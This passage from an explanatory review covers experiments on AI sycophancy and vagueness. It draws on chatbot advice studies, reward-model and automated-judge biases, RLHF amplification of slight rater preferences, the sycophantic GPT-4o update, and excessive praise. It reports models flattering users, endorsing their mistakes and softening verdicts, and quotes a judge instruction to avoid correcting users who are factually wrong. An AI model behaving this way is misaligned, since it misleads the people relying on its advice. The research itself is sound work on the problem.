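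The claim about consultations is easier to test. Researchers could let astrologers see clients in the usual way but give half the clients a chart for the wrong date of birth, without the astrologer or the client knowing which chart they had. If the right chart matters, clients with the correct chart should later report more accurate or more useful consultations than the others. If both groups are equally satisfied, the date of birth added nothing to the consultation, though the conversation may still have been worth paying for.

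## Experiments with AI advice and AI predictions

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) reports the closest AI counterpart to Forer's personality-test experiment. In the study, 238 people read predictions about their future as investors that supposedly came from an AI model, astrology and personality psychology, but the researchers had prepared all of them in advance. The study is already dated, since no model analysed anyone and chatbots have changed a great deal since 2024.

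### Ready-made predictions with an AI label

Participants first gave the date, hour and place of their birth and took a short personality test. They then played an investment game, dividing $10,000 of virtual money among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds. Lee told them they would receive personalised predictions based on their answers and their play.

Each participant read three predictions in random order, one from each supposed source. Half the participants received flattering predictions, which described them as rational investors whose portfolios would do better than average in the long run. The other half read that they were impulsive and that their portfolios would do worse than average. Apart from their opening lines, the three predictions were almost identical. The AI version opened with a line about how AI "sifts through the noise to forecast your next move",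 and the astrological version opened with the Moon approaching Saturn.

Participants rated each prediction on a scale from 1 to 7. Lee's statistical model, which adjusts for participants' traits, gives these estimates for the predictions with the AI label:

| | Flattering | Unflattering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.20 | 3.83 | 36% |
| Personalised | 5.50 | 3.88 | 42% |
| Reliable | 4.30 | 3.39 | 27% |
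| Useful | 4.53 | 3.72 | 22% |

The percentages depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the same answers would have put the validity ratings for flattering predictions 48% above those for unflattering ones. The gap of about 1.4 points is easier to interpret. Participants rated the flattering predictions clearly above the neutral midpoint of 4 and the unflattering ones slightly below it, so they didn't believe everything labeled as AI.

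Lee concludes that people find positive predictions more believable, but the flattering text may also have been true of more people, as in the older experiments on favourable sketches. Adults who complete ten rounds of an investment game may be careful more often than they are impulsive. Lee could have checked this against how people played, since participants who kept making rash bets should have found the unflattering prediction more accurate, but the analysis didn't include that. Lee also goes too far in calling the predictions "demonstrably false". They weren't based on anyone's data, but some of them were probably right.

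The tone made about the same difference whichever source the prediction supposedly came from. Participants rated the AI and personality predictions about equally valid and the astrological ones 0.66 points lower. Snyder and colleagues had not found lower ratings for astrology in 1976, but Lee's participants saw all three sources in turn, which probably encouraged them to compare.

People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one. Holding other traits constant, each extra point of belief in the astrological prediction was associated with 0.31 extra points of belief in the AI prediction. The two texts made the same claims, which weakens this as evidence of superstition. Someone who considers themselves a careful investor could reasonably agree with both.

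A separate questionnaire about paranormal beliefs gives better evidence. A participant who scored one standard deviation above average on it rated the AI predictions about 0.4 points more valid than someone with an average score. The corresponding difference for a favourable attitude to AI was no larger. Part of the 0.4-point difference could still come from a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements, which would raise both the belief score and the validity rating.

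Analytical thinking did not detectably make participants more skeptical of the AI predictions. Lee measured it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and with questions about how much people enjoy thinking hard. Participants with higher scores rated the predictions slightly more valid, though the difference could be due to chance. This makes sense because the predictions contained no logical errors to catch. Participants could have discovered the trick by comparing their predictions with other people's, but not by reading their own more carefully.

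Lee's study therefore tests the effects of a prediction's label and tone. Nobody received a genuine prediction, so the study, like Forer's, can't show whether people would have preferred one. It also doesn't test vagueness, because "Your portfolio will do better than average" is flattering but fairly definite, and could turn out to be wrong.

### Better ratings, similar donations

Lee asked people what they believed. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice, and that whether reliance is appropriate also depends on how accurate the advice is. Several experiments from 2026 used real models and measured people's choices as well as their attitudes.

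In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. They randomly assigned participants to discuss the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

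| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing was the advice? | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Quality of the advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | – |
| Trustworthiness of the adviser (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Agreed with and reassured the participant (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the typical person with an AI adviser would have given a higher convincingness rating than about 82% of those with a human adviser. But the differences in donations were not significant. A company that looked only at the ratings would think the AI advice had made far more difference than a company that looked at the donations.

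The evidence that advice had no effect is weak, though, because the results are also compatible with the AI adviser reducing the average donation by about £10 compared with no advice. Advice might also change individual donations without changing the average, if a chatbot encouraged generous people to give more and cautious people to give less.

The high ratings can't be attributed to flattery alone. Among people with an AI adviser, those who thought it more sycophantic found it hardly more convincing (the correlation was 0.11). The AI adviser also wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and gave facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions much more often. The human advisers were strangers recruited online, with no particular knowledge of charities, so the result doesn't show that people prefer AI advice to a friend's or an accountant's.

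Still, the AI adviser tended to agree with people. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged the plan. When the researchers had the model make the decision itself, it donated the full £97 in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model had adapted to the user's perspective.

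This experiment measured liking, belief and behaviour. It couldn't measure whether the advice was correct, because there is no correct amount to give to charity, so it can't show whether the AI adviser deserved its higher ratings.

### A more sycophantic chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked participants which way they were leaning before anyone talked to a chatbot. An experimenter needs to know this to test whether agreeable advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. The 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, or deciding how much to give a stranger.

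After stating their leaning, participants made the decision immediately in some tasks and talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding in others. The chatbot was either ordinary or had an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Participants didn't know which version they had.

The researchers measured how far apart the two sides ended up:

gap = average choice of people leaning towards more − average choice of people leaning towards less

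They expressed the gap in standard deviations so that they could combine tasks about dollars, hours and percentages.

| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two sides' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, yet it brought the two sides about a fifth closer together. The more sycophantic version left them about as far apart as they would have been without a chatbot. Sycophancy therefore affected decisions by removing most of the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the two sides further apart.

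One conversation suggests how an agreeable chatbot can have a moderating effect. A participant was leaning towards doing a large number of paid counting jobs. The ordinary chatbot first replied that more jobs could bring in more money but that it was important not to overcommit. That advice would suit almost any decision, like the double-headed statements on Sundberg's list. When the participant asked how long a job would take, the chatbot said it depended on the size of the table and the person's speed. It gave a specific answer, useful for planning, only after the participant mentioned an 8 × 8 table. It then worked out that there were 64 numbers to check, which would take a minute or two.

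Two-sided replies like the first might move people towards the middle without telling them anything new. In the tasks with a correct answer, however, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller, a modest improvement that provides some evidence against this explanation. In the tasks about taste or morality, nobody can tell whether a more moderate choice was better. Conlon and Schwardmann note that people became more confident in those tasks too, but confidence is poor evidence of good advice. The more sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence by more than the ordinary one did, but apparently reduced their errors by less.

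The extra instruction roughly doubled the chatbot's bias towards arguments that supported the user, but it lowered the average usefulness rating by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale and enjoyment by 0.03 points. The choice of model made more difference, with the newer GPT-5.2 rated more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points. It is encouraging that people didn't rate the more sycophantic chatbot higher, but a company would need thousands of ratings to notice that they disliked the extra sycophancy.

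This is the most complete of the 2026 experiments because it measured liking, confidence, behaviour and, in some tasks, correctness. Its main limit is its subject matter, since few people have a personal stake in estimating a stranger's tax bill. Sycophancy may do more harm when the advice concerns someone's marriage, politics or business plan, because they, like the café owner, have much more reason to want a particular answer.

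### Advice that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people can recognise a bad adviser. They wrote 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, which people in a trial run answered correctly only 47% of the time. Participants answered all 30, then discussed five with a language model that argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it.

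In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The researchers then recorded whether it persuaded the participant in the fifth. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some experiments but not in others.

| | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong | Ratio |
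|---|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Participants didn't learn them | 38% | 48% | 0.8 |

The last column shows the likelihood ratio for being persuaded, used as a test for a good adviser. When people could see the answers, their trust was fairly informative. When they couldn't, the model that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right. (The difference between 38% and 48% was not significant.) People who rate AI advice are usually in the second situation, because they don't yet know how the advice turned out.

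The questions were deliberately difficult, and in some of the experiments the fifth question was the one the participant had felt least sure about. When people were very confident of their answer, the model persuaded them more easily of something true than of something false. Knowledge therefore gives some protection, as it did for the doctoral students who could tell informative personality descriptions from Barnum statements.

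Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Conlon and Schwardmann found that it predicted decisions less well than the chatbot's choice of arguments did. The findings may be compatible because the experiments looked at different kinds of influence. An adviser who wants to change someone's mind may need to put them at ease first, whereas someone who already favours a plan needs arguments for it more than compliments. Neither team varied flattery while holding everything else constant, so neither comparison isolates its effect.

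### Warm replies with the same verdict

People may have good reasons to value a considerate reply, even if flattery can help an adviser mislead them and a company might therefore want to train its model to be blunt. Psychologists call language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view "conversational receptiveness". Examples include acknowledging the view, pointing out areas of agreement and hedging one's own claims. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from giving in to the user. For example, if a model rates a user's poem unfavorably, its reply can acknowledge the poem's appeal and still point out important flaws. The reply is receptive without being sycophantic because the user's opinion hasn't changed the model's assessment.

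The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They collected replies that blamed the poster, some by other users and some by language models, and had models rewrite each reply to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. Then 200 people each compared the original and rewritten replies to five posts.

| | Replies by people | Replies by models |
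|---|---|---|
| Increase in quality rating (1 to 7) | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Which reply would the person asking listen to? (−2 to +2) | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Whom would you ask for advice yourself? (−2 to +2) | 0.99 | 0.20 |

In the last two rows, +2 means a definite preference for the rewritten reply. The effect was much smaller for models' replies, probably because they were already far more receptive than the average Reddit comment. Participants who agreed that the person asking was in the wrong preferred the rewritten replies at least as strongly, so they weren't simply taking that person's side.

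This supports the view that warmth and empty flattery are different. It also shows a problem with some measures of sycophancy, which count validation and positive language as warning signs. In a larger set of human replies, rewriting raised the sycophancy scores even though 97.9% of the verdicts stayed the same. An evaluation using those scores would penalise a model for tactfully telling people they were wrong.

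A model's verdict can still soften along with its tone. To measure this, Isley and colleagues gave models each conflict twice, once as the user told it and once as a neutral third-person account. A case scores 1 if the model's verdict puts more blame on the user with the neutral account, 0 if it puts less, and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. An average of 0.5 means that the user's version makes no overall difference. When the researchers simply instructed Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its average rose from 0.47 to 0.56. At 0.56, the share of verdicts that the user's version softened was 12 percentage points larger than the share it hardened. When the model wrote its reply first and then revised only the wording, the average was 0.48. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed a similar pattern.

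The experiment on readers measured liking and expected behaviour. The readers weren't the people who had asked for advice, and nobody checked whether those people would have listened. The experiment also kept the verdict the same but didn't control for precision. Since hedging is part of receptiveness, some rewritten replies may have been vaguer as well as kinder than the originals, and readers may have liked the vagueness too. Ratings rose by 1.5 points without any change of verdict, which is a reason for caution about using them to measure insight.

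### Vague advice against specific advice

None of these experiments compared vague advice with specific advice, and no published experiment seems to do so directly. The ideal study would give people vague and specific AI advice on the same question, then record which they preferred, which they followed and which helped them more. Votes between pairs of AI answers come close, but they record only which answer people preferred.

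The experiments closest to this question test personalised advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank shares in three drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers had chosen companies that were about equally attractive. Participants discussed their ranking with an AI model, which argued for a ranking assigned to it in advance. For half the participants, the model fitted its arguments to their values and circumstances, while the evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

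With tailored arguments, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them, and they moved more towards the model's assigned ranking. They didn't rate the model as significantly more correct, trustworthy or intelligent, or its answers as better, but they noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced. The experiment measured liking, belief and behaviour, but not correctness, because the researchers had made sure that several rankings were defensible.

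Together with two of the earlier experiments, this shows that ratings and decisions can move separately:

| What the researchers changed | Ratings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An AI adviser in place of a stranger (Maier and colleagues) | Much higher | No significant change |
| A more sycophantic chatbot (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Slightly lower | The two sides ended further apart |
| Arguments fitted to the person (Rahman and colleagues) | No significant change | More people changed their ranking |

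Tailored arguments can sound specific without containing any insight into the decision. Rahman and colleagues describe an example from June 2026, when OpenAI introduced a feature that lets ChatGPT use people's financial details. The announcement showed a generic and a personalised answer to the same request for help saving money. Both recommended spending less and automating savings, but the personalised one mentioned the user's location and salary. The user had presumably supplied those details, as the palm reader's client did, and the recommendations would suit almost anyone.

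People can tell when a model uses information about them. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied relationship advice over repeated conversations, and participants rated two personalised versions of a model as more personalised than the ordinary version, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. But flattery alone can have a similar effect. In Lee's experiment, participants rated flattering predictions about 0.9 standard deviations higher for personalisation than unflattering ones, although neither kind used any information about them. The two studies used different scales and tasks, so the exact sizes aren't comparable, but a high personalisation rating could mean either that the model used information about the user or only that it flattered them.

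The missing experiment would need at least three kinds of answer to the café owner's question: a general one, a specific one based on the café's accounts, and an equally specific one with invented figures. If owners preferred both specific answers to the general one, that would show they like detail. It would show they can recognise insight only if they also preferred the answer with real figures to the one with invented figures. Telling those two apart could be difficult, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase people's trust in an AI answer even when the sources only weakly support it.

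## What preference labels and automated judges reward

AI companies train reward models on preference labels, which are votes between pairs of answers. Many companies also use automated judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers in place of people. If the voters, reward models or automated judges favour vague or flattering answers, chatbots can learn to give them.

### How training magnifies a slight preference

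*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a bias in preference labels becomes a tendency of the trained model. The paper is about agreement with users' false beliefs, but the same mathematics applies to vagueness.

Suppose people choose a vague answer over a specific one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these votes will score vague answers about 0.2 points higher. Training then moves the language model towards high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it from changing too much. In the ideal case,

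odds of a vague answer after training = odds before training × e^(β × 0.2)

where β is how strongly the training favours high scores over staying the same. If half of the model's answers were vague before training, the result depends heavily on β:

| β | Vague answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

So a model can end up giving vague answers nearly all the time even if its raters only slightly preferred them. The same training would make vague answers rarer if raters slightly preferred specific ones. It would have little effect if the model almost never gave vague answers to begin with, because this training mostly changes how often the model gives answers it already produces.

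The calculation assumes that every vague answer gets the same score. When scores vary, a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 60% of voters choose the flattering answer, but in the tenth the flattery is so blatant that only 2% do. Flattering answers win 54% of all votes, yet their average score is slightly lower than that of the other answers. Under strong optimization pressure, however, a handful of flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can make a model more sycophantic even if flattering answers score lower on average.

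Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies got a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

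The reward models therefore gave higher scores to correcting the user's mistake on most questions, but to agreeing with it on a third of them. The researchers had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply endorsed the user's mistake more often on that third and less often on the rest. A company that checked only the average could miss that its model was getting worse on a third of the questions.

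Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that votes are most biased when people judge answers to their own questions, because they may share the mistake in the question. The café owner who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up is also judging an answer to their own question.

Training on user votes probably helped make the April 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI believes that adding these votes as a reward signal, along with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and none of the company's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't show how much the votes contributed.

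### Pairs of answers that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether reward models and automated judges favour five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They called an answer vague if it made broad statements about many aspects of a topic but gave little concrete information about the question.

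Ordinary answers differ in many ways, so the researchers made pairs meant to differ in only one. They had GPT-4o write an answer and then rewrite it with more of the chosen feature. Rewriting can change other things, such as style, so GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites. For vagueness, they asked for a broad overview without much detail, and then for an answer of about the same length that explored the most relevant point in depth.

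One question asked how researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language, have worked on programs that ask clarifying questions. In shortened paraphrase, the two answers were:

| Specific answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|
| Newer models such as BERT and GPT handle context better, so they ask more fitting questions. Developers can train them further on dialogues that contain ambiguities. | This multifaceted area touches on numerous aspects of dialogue. It uses an array of datasets and a spectrum of methods, and has implications for various fields. |

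The vague answer would also describe research on machine translation or speech recognition. Most of the human voters chose the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

For each feature, the researchers collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and calculated two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model chose the answer with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model disagreed with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, the reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did but disagreed with the majority on 41% of the pairs.

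In the pairs testing vagueness, the reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Random choices would have differed on about half, so the models' scores were no help in predicting what these voters preferred.

Averaged across the five features, people mildly preferred answers with less of a feature (the correlation between the amount of a feature and being preferred was −0.12), while a reward model moderately favoured answers with more (+0.36). The automated judges favoured flattery more strongly than the reward models did. They chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

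The exact percentages may not apply to current models, because the models tested are now old. The four reward models were versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the automated judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra examples. They took existing pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague, and trained the reward models to score the winning answer higher. They did the same for the other features.

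| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Retraining lowered the reward models' average disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the improvement was large for vagueness and jargon, with no clear change for the rest. The models' scores on a general test of quality stayed about the same. Retraining against vagueness therefore seems worthwhile, although nobody in this study trained a chatbot with the corrected reward models. Retraining against sycophancy made the reward models choose sycophantic answers less often, but they had already been choosing them slightly less often than people did, so the change didn't bring them closer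 to people.

### Whether people share the taste for vagueness

The votes suggest that people, unlike the automated judges, don't favor a vague answer when they can see a specific one beside it. If so, a company could make raters less likely to reward vagueness by showing them two answers at a time.

However, the votes on the vagueness pairs came from three of the researchers. Paid crowdworkers judged the other four features, but the vagueness questions needed expert knowledge of natural language processing research. The three researchers knew the subject and the purpose of the pairs, so they probably recognised the vague answers. Their votes show that experts can reject vagueness, as the doctoral students did in Schroeder and Lesyk's experiment, but do not show whether less knowledgeable raters would.

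Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs judged by other people, taken from the data used to train the reward models. The correlation between vagueness and those people's choices was about the same as in the researchers' own votes. This makes it less likely that the result came only from the researchers' expertise, but the answers in those pairs also differed in many other ways.

Seeing both texts doesn't always help. Merrens and Richards's students preferred a general personality sketch to their real results when they saw both. Unlike an answer about research methods, the sketch was supposedly about the students themselves, so a café owner choosing between two assessments of the café may be more like the students than the researchers.

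If people don't favour vagueness, the reward models must have acquired the preference in some other way, perhaps by learning to favour something that often accompanies it. In the training data, when only one of the two answers was a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. The vague answer about clarifying questions was organised under short labels, such as "Data Utilization", while the specific one was in prose. The reward model may have been responding partly to the layout, in which case the rewriting didn't isolate vagueness as well as the researchers intended.

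### Penalties for doubt and rewards for false precision

Reward models seem to score cautious answers lower, even if they favour vague ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a standard ranking, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

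The bias against hedging may come from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined human preference labels and found that raters tended to reject answers with hedging words but didn't favour answers with emphatic words such as "undoubtedly". A reward model showed a similar pattern and scored plain statements highest.

An answer can express uncertainty without being vague. A reward model that marked down "I think there's a 15% chance that the new café covers its costs" and marked up "The new café has real potential" would train a chatbot to sound sure while saying little. The bias against expressed uncertainty and the bias toward vague answers were found in studies of different reward models, so it isn't certain that any one model has both.

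Automated judges can also overrate detail. *BiasScope* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tended to favour precise-looking answers over simpler correct ones, even when the precise details were wrong. The model also tended to favour specific, actionable advice when the situation called for caution. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges and reward models for 12 biases, including this "concreteness bias". In its example, the correct answer is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the wrong one is that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90.

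These findings can be consistent with the preference for vagueness, because a broad overview and a string of decimals can both look thorough to a judge that doesn't check the content. The café owner's chatbot could therefore earn a high score with an empty summary or an invented break-even figure. Training a judge to penalize vagueness would stop it from rewarding the empty summary but might make it more likely to reward the invented figure.

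Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured padded answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. The researchers could reduce the biases about length and hedging by removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal activity. This method did not work well for sycophancy, probably because whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what the user said and whether it was true.

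### Agreement in three collections of human votes

Whether the user is right also matters when measuring sycophancy in human votes. If a user says that Paris is the capital of France, voters should prefer the answer that agrees. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three public collections of votes. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena collected votes from visitors to a website, and Community Alignment collected them from people in five countries.

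The researchers kept conversations in which the user made at least one claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which voters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
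|---|---|---|---|
| Voters preferred the more agreeable answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| The answers were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Voters preferred the less agreeable answer | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, voters slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, often when the user was right. In HH-RLHF this preference was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena's voters showed the opposite pattern, strongly favouring answers that agreed with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's voters slightly favoured answers that challenged such claims.

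The gap also varied with the user's attitude. In Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8 when the user was right and seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. It was −3.5 when the user was wrong but open to correction, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

People prefer agreement partly because they reasonably dislike being contradicted when they are right. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was 4.1 percentage points less likely than the other answer to push back inappropriately, and 2.0 points more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the votes don't support the simple claim that people generally reward flattery.

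The grader may be a weak point because it is also an automated judge. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test answers, and its mistakes were all cases where it flagged agreement that the humans thought acceptable. When the researchers repeated the analysis with two other language models, the gaps stayed positive in all three collections, though the models' judgments of individual pairs often differed. The direction of the gaps is therefore more reliable than their exact sizes.

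A small gap in the votes could still have a large effect on a chatbot. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, voters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena preferred it about 59% of the time, more than the 55% in the calculation above. Even if voters correctly favor agreement with valid claims, a reward model trained on their votes could learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on these votes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

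They recommend that companies check preference labels separately for valid and invalid claims and rebalance them before training. This seems more promising than looking for voters who dislike agreement, because those voters might teach a chatbot to contradict people who are right.

### Instructions that reward agreement

Developers can also introduce sycophancy through the instructions they give an automated judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for each. They didn't mention sycophancy in the request, but for social harmony, Claude Opus wrote that the judge should favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

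The researchers then used a judge with these instructions to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. For comparison, they trained other copies using a judge instructed to favour the opposite of each value. After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average when the judge favoured the values and 36.9% when it favoured their opposites. The difference had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. By the end, inappropriate agreement was more common when the judge favoured the value than when it favoured the opposite, for all 20 values.

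This experiment traces a judge's preference through to a model's behaviour, but the effect was small, and the researchers had chosen values that would produce it. Of 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. When the judge had neutral instructions, the rate of inappropriate agreement was still 37.9%, so most of this small model's inappropriate agreement did not come from the special instructions.

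Training a model to be warm can have a similar effect without votes or judges. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content, and trained five models to imitate them. The warm models made errors about 7 percentage points more often than the original models, and 11 points more often when the user stated a false belief. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies showed no such general decline in accuracy.

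A developer might avoid this by having the chatbot write its reply and then revise only the wording, as Isley and colleagues did to keep verdicts from softening. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this approach.

### How often models praise too much

A chatbot can call an argument brilliant and still reject its conclusion. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured praise separately from agreement in *Sycophantic Praise*. They considered praise excessive if it exceeded what the user's contribution deserved, given what one would expect from that user. For example, "Great job!" is suitable for a five-year-old who solves a sum, but excessive for an engineer who solves the same one.

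Two of the researchers judged 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude's, but the rates depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics questions | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Chemistry questions | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Moral reasoning | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| Profound-sounding statements | 26.2% | 25.0% |

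On school mathematics problems, GPT-5.4's rate was 2.8%. The overall figures therefore depend on the researchers' mix of subjects and can't be taken as rates for everyday use. They also depend on a judgement about how much praise is too much. Two experienced schoolteachers given only a definition of praise agreed moderately with each other and somewhat less with the researchers.

Such disagreements can't explain so large a difference between subjects. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, which limits how much a chatbot can plausibly praise it. Moral arguments and business plans can't be checked this way, and people ask for advice about them because they can't easily judge them on their own. The café owner's question is closer to the moral arguments than to mathematics, though the researchers didn't test business advice.

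The profound-sounding statements had little or no meaning, but Claude praised one of them, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", for its "poetic, contemplative quality" and called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" interesting. This resembles the way people find personal meaning in the general statements of a Barnum sketch. A model that does this in conversation may also be a poor judge of whether another model's answer has any substance, although replying to a user and grading an answer are different tasks.

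Vennemeyer and colleagues also built an automatic measure, which estimates how much praise a reply contains and subtracts how much the user deserved. By this measure, the amount of praise changed little with the quality of the contribution. Between the tenth of cases that deserved the least praise and the tenth that deserved the most, the estimated amount deserved rose from 0.04 to 8.12 on their scale, while the average amount given rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Praise from GPT-5.4 is thus weak evidence that an idea is good. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate of excessive praise from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B.

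Automated judges are not yet a good safeguard against excessive praise. When GPT-5.4 scored pairs of replies for sycophancy, where only one reply in each pair had excessive praise, it gave that reply the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' measure was right 92% of the time, partly because it accounts for the quality of the user's contribution. A developer can supply that information for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but somebody would first have to assess a café owner's business plan.

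## Scoring forecasts so that vagueness costs marks

A business plan is hard to grade, but you can check a forecast about it against what happens. If a chatbot gives a new café a 15% chance of covering its costs, the café's accounts will eventually show whether it did, however the forecast sounded to the owner. This check doesn't work for forecasts vague enough to fit almost any outcome, a problem intelligence analysts ran into decades before chatbots existed.

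### What analysts meant by "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies concluded in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that prepared the estimate, recalls in his mid-1960s essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because his staff had assumed much lower odds.

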